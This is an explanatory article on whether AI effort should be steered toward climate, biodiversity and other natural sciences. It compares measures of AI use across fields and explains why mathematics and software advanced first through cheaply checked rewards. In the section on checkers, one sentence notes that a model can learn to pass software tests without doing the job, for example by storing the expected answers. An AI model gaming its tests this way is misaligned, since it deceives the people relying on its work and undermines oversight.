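# Should AI effort be directed toward climate, biodiversity and other natural sciences?

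## What it means to direct AI toward a science

Many sciences now use artificial intelligence (AI) as a research tool, but it has advanced much further in some than in others, and mathematics and software have gained the most. Some researchers argue that the natural sciences, above all climate and biodiversity research, get too little AI effort, and that companies, governments and funders should deliberately direct more of it to them. Others reply that better AI will reach those sciences anyway, that nobody outside the companies has much say in where the effort goes, or that trying to redirect it would harm science.

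AI effort means the compute (time on specialised chips), researchers, data work and money that people devote to making AI good at something or using it for that purpose. Steering means deliberately moving AI effort toward a chosen field, by any means and by anyone. A proposal to "direct AI to climate" is a proposal to steer, but the phrase leaves open what would move. It could mean redirecting the training of large models, the use of existing models, the building of new models for one job, or the people, measurements and laboratories that all of these depend on.

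### What there is to direct

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, are large models built to handle many tasks. Developers first train them to predict text from a very large collection, then train them further on tasks whose answers can be scored. At both stages, someone chooses the training material. Directing this training toward climate could mean writing thousands of gradable exercises in atmospheric physics and giving them a larger share of the training run.

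Laboratories already direct AI toward other fields, such as software. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, two of Google's best-known protein researchers, John Jumper and Jonas Adler, joined an internal team called "Code Strike" early in 2026. Google wanted its AI to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI at programming.

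One way to direct AI toward a science is to choose what to run an existing model on, since every run uses compute. For *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a review of more than 8,500 academic publications on sustainability, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) analysed the literature with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was already trained. Directing AI to climate in this sense requires a question and computing time, but no new training.

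It can also be a large one. AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In Cleo Abram's interview *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that after AlphaFold worked, his team was planning the traditional service, in which scientists send in a sequence and wait for a structure. During the meeting, he worked out on his phone that they could instead run AlphaFold on every protein known to science, about 200 million of them, and put the results in a free database. At ten seconds per protein, that would take one machine about 63 years, or 63 machines one year.

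AlphaFold belongs to another category, the specialist model, which learns from one field's data to do one kind of task. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture at Cambridge, Hassabis (2025) listed what DeepMind looks for in a problem for such models: far too many possible answers to try one by one, a clear objective to optimise, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator that can generate more.

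Some climate problems fit that description well. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), which argues for "planet-centered" AI, gives the example of a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, so the operator can get more energy from the whole farm by coordinating which way the turbines face. The goal is clear, the system has stable boundaries, and anyone can measure success with a meter. Here, directing AI toward climate means building a system that only controls the direction the turbines face.

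Directing AI toward a science also involves the data and expertise around the models. AlphaFold learned from protein structures determined in laboratories, but environmental research has much patchier data. Pérez-Ortiz, drawing on a review of 792 articles about AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, reports that satellite imagery dominates environmental applications, while soil health and interactions among species remain underexplored. Very few of the articles combined advanced AI with deep knowledge of sustainability. Directing AI to climate might therefore mean paying field crews to sample soil, or funding a post for someone trained in both subjects, without spending anything on chips.

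Different people control these kinds of effort. Only a few companies train the largest general-purpose models, so a ministry that wants to change that training has to persuade, pay or compel them. The ministry can fund soil sampling without asking them.

### The case for steering

The best-known statement in favour of directing AI toward science comes from Hassabis, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper for AlphaFold. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In April 2026 Abram read the remark back to him and asked what had been gained and lost by AI leaving the laboratory sooner.

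He would have liked the best scientists to build general AI together, in an effort like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory run jointly by a group of mostly European states. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if that took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, specialist models built with the algorithms developed along the way would have delivered cures, new energy sources or new materials.

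Hassabis also explained why it went otherwise. Language turned out to be much easier for machines than he and other optimists had expected. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public took to it, the companies found themselves in a commercial race, in addition to the rivalry between the United States and China. He saw benefits in this as well as losses. He said that progress is faster, ordinary people can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, society can adjust gradually, and millions of users expose faults that in-house testing would miss.

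So the remark supports a narrower position than people might take from it. Hassabis was talking about pace and order, with specialist models first and general ones later, and mostly about medicine. Climate comes up in the interview only in passing, through hardier crops, cleaner energy and better-run electricity grids. The remark isn't evidence that he supports training general-purpose models on ecology.

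Hassabis has also long held a version of the opposing view. McDowell (2026) reports from a conversation at Stanford that when Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. In the Cambridge lecture, he said he still fundamentally believed in this. The two positions are compatible if developers build specialist models while working on the general one, but they conflict once the two efforts compete for the same researchers and chips.

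At DeepMind the two approaches did compete, and the general one has gained ground. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to 凤凰网科技, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said that for nine years the strategy had been to build each project around one grand scientific challenge, and that this had changed. DeepMind now emphasizes systems powered by Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that help scientists and eventually automate parts of their research. Some AlphaFold staff moved to such projects, though others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent.

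The outside scientists who spoke to Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* took the breakup calmly, though it could be read as abandoning the very work Hassabis wished there had been more of. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, was not surprised, because DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly show success and had succeeded. He added that many related problems remain open, such as how proteins switch between shapes as they work. *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, recounts that a week after the news Hassabis gave up the daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He keeps responsibility for scientific research.

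Galaz and colleagues argue for steering AI from within the environmental sciences. Their report, published jointly by the Stockholm Resilience Centre and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, covers eight areas, including freshwater, the oceans, cities and the workings of the Earth system. They recommend that researchers use AI to gather data, make predictions and support decisions, which mostly requires building specialist models or running models that are already trained. They call the responsible use of AI in sustainability research an "urgent necessity". They want researchers, companies and decision-makers to shape AI development to serve a just and safe future, and they also address funding agencies and philanthropies.

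The report cautions that AI uses energy and water and creates electronic waste, that its outputs carry biases, and that access to it is unequal. It also says that whether AI will add to emissions or reduce them in the long run is still contested. Google DeepMind, where two of the authors work, paid for the workshop behind the report, the travel, the research assistance and the layout. The editors picked the eight areas in advance and acknowledge that other choices might have led to different results. The report is good evidence of what specialists in these fields hope to do with AI, but weaker evidence of how much they would achieve.

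Pérez-Ortiz's recommendation is broader and harder to budget for. It is that machine learning as a whole should treat systemic risk, long-term impact and global goals as primary design aims, from choosing a problem to deployment. The argument rests on a distinction between "tame" problems, such as the wind farm, and "wicked" ones, where people disagree about the goal, every intervention changes the system, and nobody can safely learn by trial and error. Conserving biodiversity is a wicked problem. Pérez-Ortiz reserves the full planet-centred approach for wicked problems and considers standard AI practice fine for tame ones.

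Self-driving cars show what Pérez-Ortiz is worried about. In one estimate, their more efficient driving cuts operating emissions by 21% on average. But people travel more when travel is easier, and estimates of the extra household mileage range from 2% to 47%. When manufacturing, added use and infrastructure are included, a self-driving electric car may emit about 8% more than an ordinary electric one, even though an engineer who measured only the car's operating emissions would conclude that it helps the climate.

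Pérez-Ortiz wants experts to assess where AI offers the most leverage compared with other interventions before anyone builds anything. The paper cites an analysis of a world model, Earth4All, in which six of 21 proposed global policies produced most of the improvement. The most important policies concerned energy, inequality and poverty. Such an assessment could favor spending on something other than AI, which is an unusual possibility to allow in a paper that argues for reorienting AI toward the planet.

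### The case against

The best-funded objection is that general capability should come first, as in DeepMind's founding plan. A model that reasons, programs and plans better will be more useful to every science, so effort put into climate alone may help climate less than the same effort put into the general model.

Another objection is that steering cannot work, because commercial and geopolitical competition determines where AI effort goes, and funders and ministries have little influence over either. Hassabis ran one of the leading laboratories, and the work still did not happen in the order he wanted.

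Directing AI toward a science might also succeed but distort that science. Researchers would shift toward questions that suit AI tools, and the companies that supply those tools would shape what the field studies.

Finally, some people don't want to wait for AI. They argue that governments already know how to cut emissions and protect habitats but lack the money and political will, so the promise of future AI mostly gives them a reason to delay.

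### What a judge of a proposal has to answer

A funder, ministry, laboratory or citizen considering a proposal to steer AI has to work through roughly the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly would move: general training, machine time, a specialist model, or people and data? Who controls it now?
2. How much AI effort does the science get today, and how does that compare with mathematics and software?
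3. Why is there a gap? Profit, the cost of checking answers and a shortage of data would each call for a different response.
4. Would one more unit of effort do society more good in this science than where it is now? A field can get little because people neglect it, or because it isn't ready to use more.
5. Which step holds this particular science back, and can AI speed up that step? The answer for climate may not hold for biodiversity.
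6. What would the same researchers and chips have produced elsewhere, and how much of that would have reached the science anyway? Would the shift make the longer-term development of AI safer or more dangerous?
7. By what means could this particular funder or government move the effort, and how much of the result would have come about without it?
8. What would show, early enough to stop, that the money was bending the science toward whatever AI happens to do well?

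## Measuring where AI effort goes now

Anyone who claims that the natural sciences get too little AI effort needs a way to measure it. People have counted papers, models, chatbot sessions, dollars and product launches, and the results don't all agree. Each count also needs a baseline. A small science may produce few AI papers simply because it produces few papers of any kind, so it usually helps to measure AI's share of a field's papers, or to compare a field's share of AI use with its share of researchers.

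### Papers

The broadest count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025 in the Web of Science, a large database of scholarly publications, up 26% from 63,547 in 2024. AI-related work now makes up 6.8% of natural science publications, up from less than 1% in 2010.

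Earth science has the highest AI share, at 8.8% of its papers, ahead of the life sciences at 6.5% and the physical sciences at 5.8%, which makes it hard to describe the field as simply neglected. It has the fewest AI papers, about 20,460, because the field is small. Dividing that count by the more exact share of 8.79% gives about 233,000 Earth science papers in all, and the same calculation gives about 566,000 for the physical sciences. At the physical sciences' rate, Earth science would have produced only about 13,600 AI papers. Only the growth figures lend some support to the idea of neglect, with AI papers rising by 23% in Earth science in 2025 and by 27% to 28% in the other two groups.

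People who complain that Earth science is neglected usually mean relative to software and mathematics, and these publication figures don't allow that comparison. Stanford HAI counts mathematics as one of 17 subjects in the physical sciences, alongside physics, chemistry and optics. That category has the lowest AI share, although mathematics is one of the subjects in which AI has advanced furthest, and the chart doesn't show mathematics separately. The count leaves out computer science entirely.

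The categories are also blurry. The list of physical sciences includes geology, oceanography and meteorology, which most people would call Earth science, so it is hard to know which category a paper on ocean currents was counted in. A paper can belong to more than one category, but the three categories add up to only about 2,300 papers more than the total without duplicates, so few papers were counted more than once. Climate and biodiversity are not counted separately.

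Stanford HAI cautions that the number of papers mentioning AI is not a measure of the quality of the discoveries. A paper that sorts satellite photographs with a small, decades-old kind of classifier counts as much as the AlphaFold paper. Papers also mostly reflect the choices of researchers at universities and institutes. A company can spend a fortune making its model better at programming without adding anything to the Web of Science. The 8.8% is good evidence that Earth scientists have taken up AI readily, but it doesn't show how much the companies have done for them.

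A high overall share can also hide neglect of particular topics within a field. Pérez-Ortiz reports that the 792 articles on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals fall into silos, in which forecasting and system optimisation dominate. Researchers tend to pick problems with plenty of data and an easy way to score the result. Thousands of papers can therefore go to forecasts and satellite images while very few deal with soil. The 792 articles aren't a sample of Earth science, since the goals also cover areas such as poverty and health, and they are few beside the 20,460 that Earth scientists published in one year. Still, the review gives funders a reason to ask about particular topics instead of whole sciences.

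### Specialist models

Another approach is to count the specialist AI models built for science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of them in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The inventory contains 2,690 models, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with one of the study's leaders. Their uses range from protein structure prediction to materials discovery and weather forecasting. The researchers describe the models' coverage of the disciplines as broad and found that other scientists cite the models heavily.

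That counts against any claim that AI for natural science barely exists. It doesn't show that the effort is evenly spread, because a field with five models and a field with 500 both count as covered. An inventory also gives every model the same weight. AlphaFold, which has served more than 3 million researchers according to the news-summary site daily.dev, would count the same as a model used only by the doctoral student who built it.

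Stanford HAI found that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, often working across borders, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI. The Earth science datasets in its survey came entirely from governments and universities. In weather and climate, however, companies lead in developing foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). A ministry funding AI weather models would therefore be joining a field where companies are already at work, while in soil science or ecology it might be the main backer.

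### Use of general-purpose models

Companies that run chatbots can see what people do with them, and in 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published studies of scientists' use.

Codreanu and colleagues filtered about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini in three steps. A classifier removed anything that wasn't work or that belonged to education, a second filter kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated, and a third separated science from the other things people in those occupations do. They found that scientific occupations account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, so scientists as a group are already using general-purpose AI.

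The same study shows why chatbot records are an incomplete measure. Scientists use general-purpose models for coding, general analysis and manuscripts, and specialist models for predictions, simulation and classifying data, with little overlap between the two. In the study's survey, they used specialist models about as much as coding assistants. A forecaster who runs an AI weather model but never uses a chatbot would not appear in the Gemini sample.

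By August 2025, software development made up more than a third of all use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, as eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports. Scientific tasks made up just over 7%, up from 6% at the start of that year, so software's share was about five times as large. These figures are more than a year old. One would also expect a gap even if nobody had neglected science, because far more people write software for a living than do research.

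Comparing researchers only with other researchers avoids this problem. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), Anthropic's researchers took sessions from August and September 2026 and had a language model assign each to one of 34 fields. They then compared each field's share of the sessions with its share of the world's researchers.

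Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions. But computer science, with 4.3% of the world's researchers, accounted for 11.9% of sessions in the ordinary chat and office versions of Claude and 32.7% in Claude Code, the version for programming. Across both samples, computer scientists had about a fifth of the sessions, between four and five times their share of researchers. The imbalance was greater for the subfield of AI and machine learning, which had 1.2% of researchers and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences also had a larger share of chat sessions than of researchers, while chemistry and medicine had a smaller one.

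Natural scientists write a lot of code, but 박 notes that the classifier was told to go by the topic of the research and ignore the tool. A climate scientist's programming should therefore count toward climate, not computer science. Computational biologists and computational neuroscientists also came out as heavy users. AI use seems to depend more on whether people work at a computer or at a bench or bedside than on whether they study mathematics or nature. If so, climate modellers may be better placed to use AI than field ecologists.

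Scientists' use of Claude also differs from how they divide their research time. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of that time but only about 12% of Claude sessions, and the share of sessions is lowest where someone has to collect the data physically. Writing takes up 16% of research time and 32% of the chat sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. Use therefore partly reflects what the models can do, and is not a reliable measure of what scientists need.

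These figures are approximate for several reasons. The classifier chose the right field for 83% of 5,000 invented transcripts and the right subfield for 74%. The sample covers only people on individual plans, so it excludes research institutes with their own contracts and automated pipelines that call Claude. Anthropic was also studying its own product.

Companies' records also differ on how researchers use AI. Anthropic found that data analysis was the most common research use of Claude. In OpenAI's January figures for ChatGPT, writing and communication ranked first and analysis and calculation last, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). The products attract different users and the companies sort conversations differently, so one company's records can't represent AI use across science.

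OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), the report behind that story, has the largest headline number. By the end of 2025, people were sending ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, up 47% from 5.7 million earlier in the year. About 1.3 million people sent them, or six or seven each. The total combines science and mathematics, so it can't be used to compare them.

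OpenAI's later study does separate the fields, with Earth and planetary sciences as one of seven. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. But these academics had all signed up for a free OpenAI research plan, so the number of Earth scientists in the sample depends on who heard about the offer and took it up. 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that the participants already wanted to use AI, and that nobody could check by hand how the messages were sorted, because software did the sorting to protect privacy.

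Low use of a coding agent in a field is weak evidence that AI companies have neglected that field. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of a study posted on Substack, covers scientists whose public researcher ID links to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February 2026, about 2.1% of them used Claude Code, a coding agent. Use was highest among economists and other social scientists, at up to 3.4%, and among the lowest in environmental science and mathematics, at about 1.4% each. But AI companies are not generally thought to have neglected mathematics. Few mathematicians may need a coding agent for their daily work, however much effort has gone into models that prove theorems. The figures are also dated, since the summary projected that adoption would reach about 10% by the end of the year.

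### Money

There appears to be no public total for private or government spending on AI for science that could be compared with overall AI investment. The available figures are scattered and hard to compare with one another.

The largest private investment here is in medicine. *Google I/O and the shift to AI science agents* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, raised $2 billion. Part of that money will presumably pay for chemistry and testing rather than AI.

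Anthropic gives researchers free credits, which Rosetrees (2026), a British charity that funds medical research, puts at up to $30,000 per project. According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the company has supported hundreds of projects. If there were fewer than 1,000 and each received the maximum, the credits would total less than $30 million, or less than 1.5% of Isomorphic's round. That total covers all the sciences and values the credits at the price Anthropic charges, not at what the computing costs the company.

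These sums are not comparable with the valuations of AI companies. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) describes AI start-ups with valuations of nearly a trillion dollars, but a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth today. It doesn't measure what the company spends this year or how it divides that spending among fields.

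Public spending is also hard to classify. Governments pay for AI in science through programmes such as the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, but research budgets rarely separate AI from satellites, ships and salaries. A proposal that relies on a claim like "only 1% of AI money goes to climate" should explain which spending counts as AI and which counts as climate, because the percentage depends almost entirely on those definitions.

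### What companies build and disclose

Product launches give a rough idea of which sciences AI companies are targeting, and so far that has mostly been molecular biology. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) presents its new research app as an expansion of the company's work in the life sciences. The app comes with more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections for areas such as genomics and single-cell research. Google's *Gemini for Science* includes a similar bundle that draws on more than 30 life-science databases and tools.

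Free access has also gone to the life sciences first. In July 2026, Rosetrees described Anthropic's offer as centred on the life sciences, with plans to widen it. By late October, Anthropic listed climate science among the fields it had supported, along with biology, medicine, physics, chemistry and mathematics. The list doesn't show how many of the projects were in climate science. Still, the launches suggest that "natural science" is too broad a category for this argument. Two of the largest AI companies have built tools specifically for biologists who study proteins. Someone who wants to show that ecology is neglected could do so more easily by comparing it with genomics than with software.

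People sometimes also cite the companies' attitude to climate change as evidence. Raimonde and Maxwell, reporting for Bloomberg in August 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions, made no net-zero pledges and published no sustainability reports, though Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that supports carbon removal. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do report emissions and have net-zero goals, but their emissions are rising steeply as they build data centres. A California law due to take effect in November requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report the emissions from their operations and energy use.

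This matters for judging how much AI harms the climate, but it has little bearing on how much AI effort goes into climate research. A company's emissions reporting doesn't show whether it trains models on atmospheric data or gives computing time to oceanographers. The reporting is fair evidence that climate ranks low among what these two companies tell investors, and anyone who wants them to move effort voluntarily will probably have to do some persuading.

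### Compute

The leading AI laboratories do not publish how they divide their compute among fields, a figure that would settle most of the argument. Outsiders don't know what share of a training run went to programming exercises and what share to physics or ecology. Both those who say that science gets too little AI effort and those who say that it gets plenty are therefore guessing.

Even without secrecy, some AI effort would be hard to assign to a field. When a developer trains a general-purpose model to predict text, the same computation improves it at chemistry, law and poetry, so there is no natural way to divide it among fields. Later training is easier to divide, because each scored exercise belongs to some field. The use of finished models is also easier to divide, since a company could add up the compute used by sessions in each field. This would be more informative than the number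 of sessions, because a coding agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a quick question about a reference. A ministry or funder negotiating with a developer could reasonably ask for both numbers.

Even with those numbers, a small share of compute wouldn't prove that a science is neglected, because some sciences can make progress with little compute. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which outperformed a model with 40 billion. In a field like that, another data scientist or another year of measurements may help more than another thousand chips.

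| Measure | Latest figure | Does it support the claim that natural science gets too little? |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of papers (Stanford HAI) | 2025: Earth science 8.8%, life sciences 6.5%, physical sciences 5.8% | No, for Earth science as a whole. It allows no comparison with software or mathematics |
| Topics in 792 articles on AI and sustainability (Pérez-Ortiz) | Forecasting, optimisation and satellite imagery dominate | Yes, for some topics, such as soil |
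| Specialist models (Codreanu and colleagues) | About 2,690, with broad coverage | Unclear. A count doesn't show the size or value of the effort |
| All use of Claude (eWeek) | August 2025: software over a third, science just over 7% | Weakly. Old, from one company, and there are more programmers than scientists |
| Research sessions with Claude (박) | 2026: computer science has 4.3% of researchers and about a fifth of sessions | Yes, for laboratory and clinical work. Less so for computational science |
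| Scientists using Claude Code (*How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*) | February 2026: about 1.4% in both environmental science and mathematics | No. Mathematics is just as low |
| Money | Single figures only, such as $2 billion for Isomorphic Labs | Unknown |
| Science products (Anthropic, Google) | Tools mainly for the life sciences | Yes, for environmental science compared with molecular biology |
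| Climate disclosure (Raimonde and Maxwell) | August 2026: no emissions reports from OpenAI or Anthropic | Hardly relevant to research effort |
| Compute by field | Laboratories do not publish it | Unknown, and it matters most |

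## Why mathematics and software came first

Although counts of papers and chatbot sessions leave open whether the natural sciences are neglected, AI has clearly advanced further in mathematics and software than in laboratory or field science. This is largely because a computer can check a proof or a program quickly and cheaply, so a developer can train a model on millions of its own attempts. Nobody can do that with experiments on living cells or forecasts about forests.

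### How a model learns from a checker

Developers begin with a model that has already learned to predict text and give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation to solve or a function to program. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. A checking program gives each attempt a score, called a verifiable reward, which is typically 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write what the successful attempts contained and less likely to write what the failed ones did. This loop can repeat with new problems millions of times over a training run.

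In one common version, training weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average for that problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The average score is 0.25, so training pushes the model toward each right attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

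A model that learns from a checker doesn't need people to write correct solutions for it to copy. It can keep any method that works, including methods no person has tried, while a model that only imitates people has trouble surpassing them.

A loop of proposing and checking answers can't run faster than the checks, which take time and money. For example, if each check takes one second, 1,000 computers can check a million answers in about 17 minutes. If each check is a two-week laboratory experiment and the laboratory can run 100 at once, checking a million answers takes more than 380 years.

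### What a check costs

Mathematics has the best checkers. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for software to check whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. People must still make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out. But they only need to do that once per theorem, however many times the model tries to prove it.

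Running a program against tests is also quick, but it proves less. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the job, for example by storing the expected answers. Developers can write more tests or hide some of them from the model, which costs far less than running a laboratory.

A prediction about what a protein does is much more expensive to check than a proof or a program. A laboratory has to make the protein and test it in a living system. A failed test may mean that the prediction was wrong or that the cells didn't produce the protein properly, so the laboratory often has to repeat the work before it can score the model.

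Ecological forecasts take even longer to check. If a model predicts that a butterfly will disappear from a valley within ten years, ecologists may have to wait the full ten years for a single result. That result could be misleading, since surveyors might miss the last few butterflies, or an unusually cold spring unrelated to the forecast might kill them. Researchers can avoid the wait by having the model predict a hidden part of an old record, but only where someone kept a good record. Climate models have the same problem over longer periods.

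AlphaFold did very well in a field where checking predictions is expensive, because it could learn from decades of existing experimental results. A science with slow experiments can therefore still suit AI if it has a good archive of past results.

### How far mathematics has gone

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released no conventional paper. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two of the main organisations behind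 Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the same day.

The proof would have been almost useless without the checker. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A referee who read 50 pages every working day would need about 20 years to finish it. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have yet to work out what they can learn from the proof about why.

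The proof overshadowed another result from the same day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams describes it as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

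Benchmarks, which score AI systems on fixed sets of tasks, show the same progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Theoretical physics has benefited too. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes how he challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his former field, and Claude did it within about a month. The task was to calculate an amplitude, which physicists use to work out how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. Each additional "loop" makes the calculation more precise and much harder, and Claude reached nine. The particles belong to a simplified theory that physicists study for its mathematics, so the work didn't need an experiment.

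### The same models on laboratory work

OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* gives much the same explanation. Progress has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on running experiments, learning from them and trying again.

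Some recent benchmarks test how well models handle that kind of work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, and must choose the next step. The researchers mark its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

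GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on FrontierMath, met 40.8% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and three other models met between 18% and 30%. The agents were better at interpreting experiments than at choosing them. On average, they met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, compared with 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first.

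In one task, a compound had set off an unusually strong early signal in cells that later died, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to test this, then ranked it second. When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. They tried similar hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all four right. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems plausible, although a hint from someone who knows the answer is a lot of help, and the model attempted each hinted task only once.

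Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers' company, Gamow Labs, is looking for partners who want this kind of data. The marking also assumes that the laboratory made the right decision. Nobody tested that assumption by running the experiments that the agents preferred. Each one could have taken weeks, so even testing whether AI can choose experiments well can be slow.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on November 6, 2026, a larger benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw data from experiments with biological samples. OpenAI was concerned that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but that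 models still fall short. Even if agents achieved a perfect score and could read results reliably, someone would still have to run the experiments that produce them.

### Text, customers and the code that builds AI

Mathematics and software came first partly because their results are easy to check, and partly because models learn from what people have written. The internet holds a vast amount of code, often with its tests, bug reports and discussions, and mathematics has centuries of textbooks and papers. By contrast, much of what a field ecologist learns in a season never reaches the internet in a form that a model can use.

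But a good checker can partly make up for a shortage of human examples. Williams thinks the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof probably exceed all the Lean code humans have ever written. Models had relatively little human-written Lean to imitate, but they can write their own, and the checker can show which parts are valid.

Demand also favored software, because companies employ many highly paid programmers and will pay for tools that save those programmers time. Mathematicians are a much smaller market, but proofs bring prestige. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes AI companies using proofs to show off what their models can do in science.

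Biology could also bring in a lot of money. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents a benchmark in computational biology. Expert reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human specialist 20 to 40 hours, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at OpenAI's figure of $200 an hour. Running the model cost several dollars. But in June the best model solved fewer than a third of the problems, and a cheap answer isn't worth much to a drug company that has to pay a specialist to check it.

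AI companies also benefit from coding models directly, because their own engineers use them to write the software that trains the next model and to run the experiments that improve it. A better coding model helps the company before it sells any subscriptions. Codreanu and colleagues mention a growing discussion of recursive self-improvement, a stage at which AI models could design, program or even train their successors. Making a model better at soil science gives a company no comparable help with building the next one.

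Software has all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes. Mathematics and theoretical physics are more informative, because AI has advanced quickly in both even though neither offers a large market and few people have written about nine-loop calculations. This suggests that easy checking matters more than sales. If so, a funder who wants to help a science with slow experiments may achieve more by paying for measurements and archives than for a larger model.

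### What scientists report

Codreanu and colleagues' survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain gives some idea of what happens when AI speeds up only part of research. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk.

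The 44% covers delays at several late stages, including laboratory work and checking what the AI produced. Gamble reports that nearly a quarter placed their constraint in physical experiments or data collection, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

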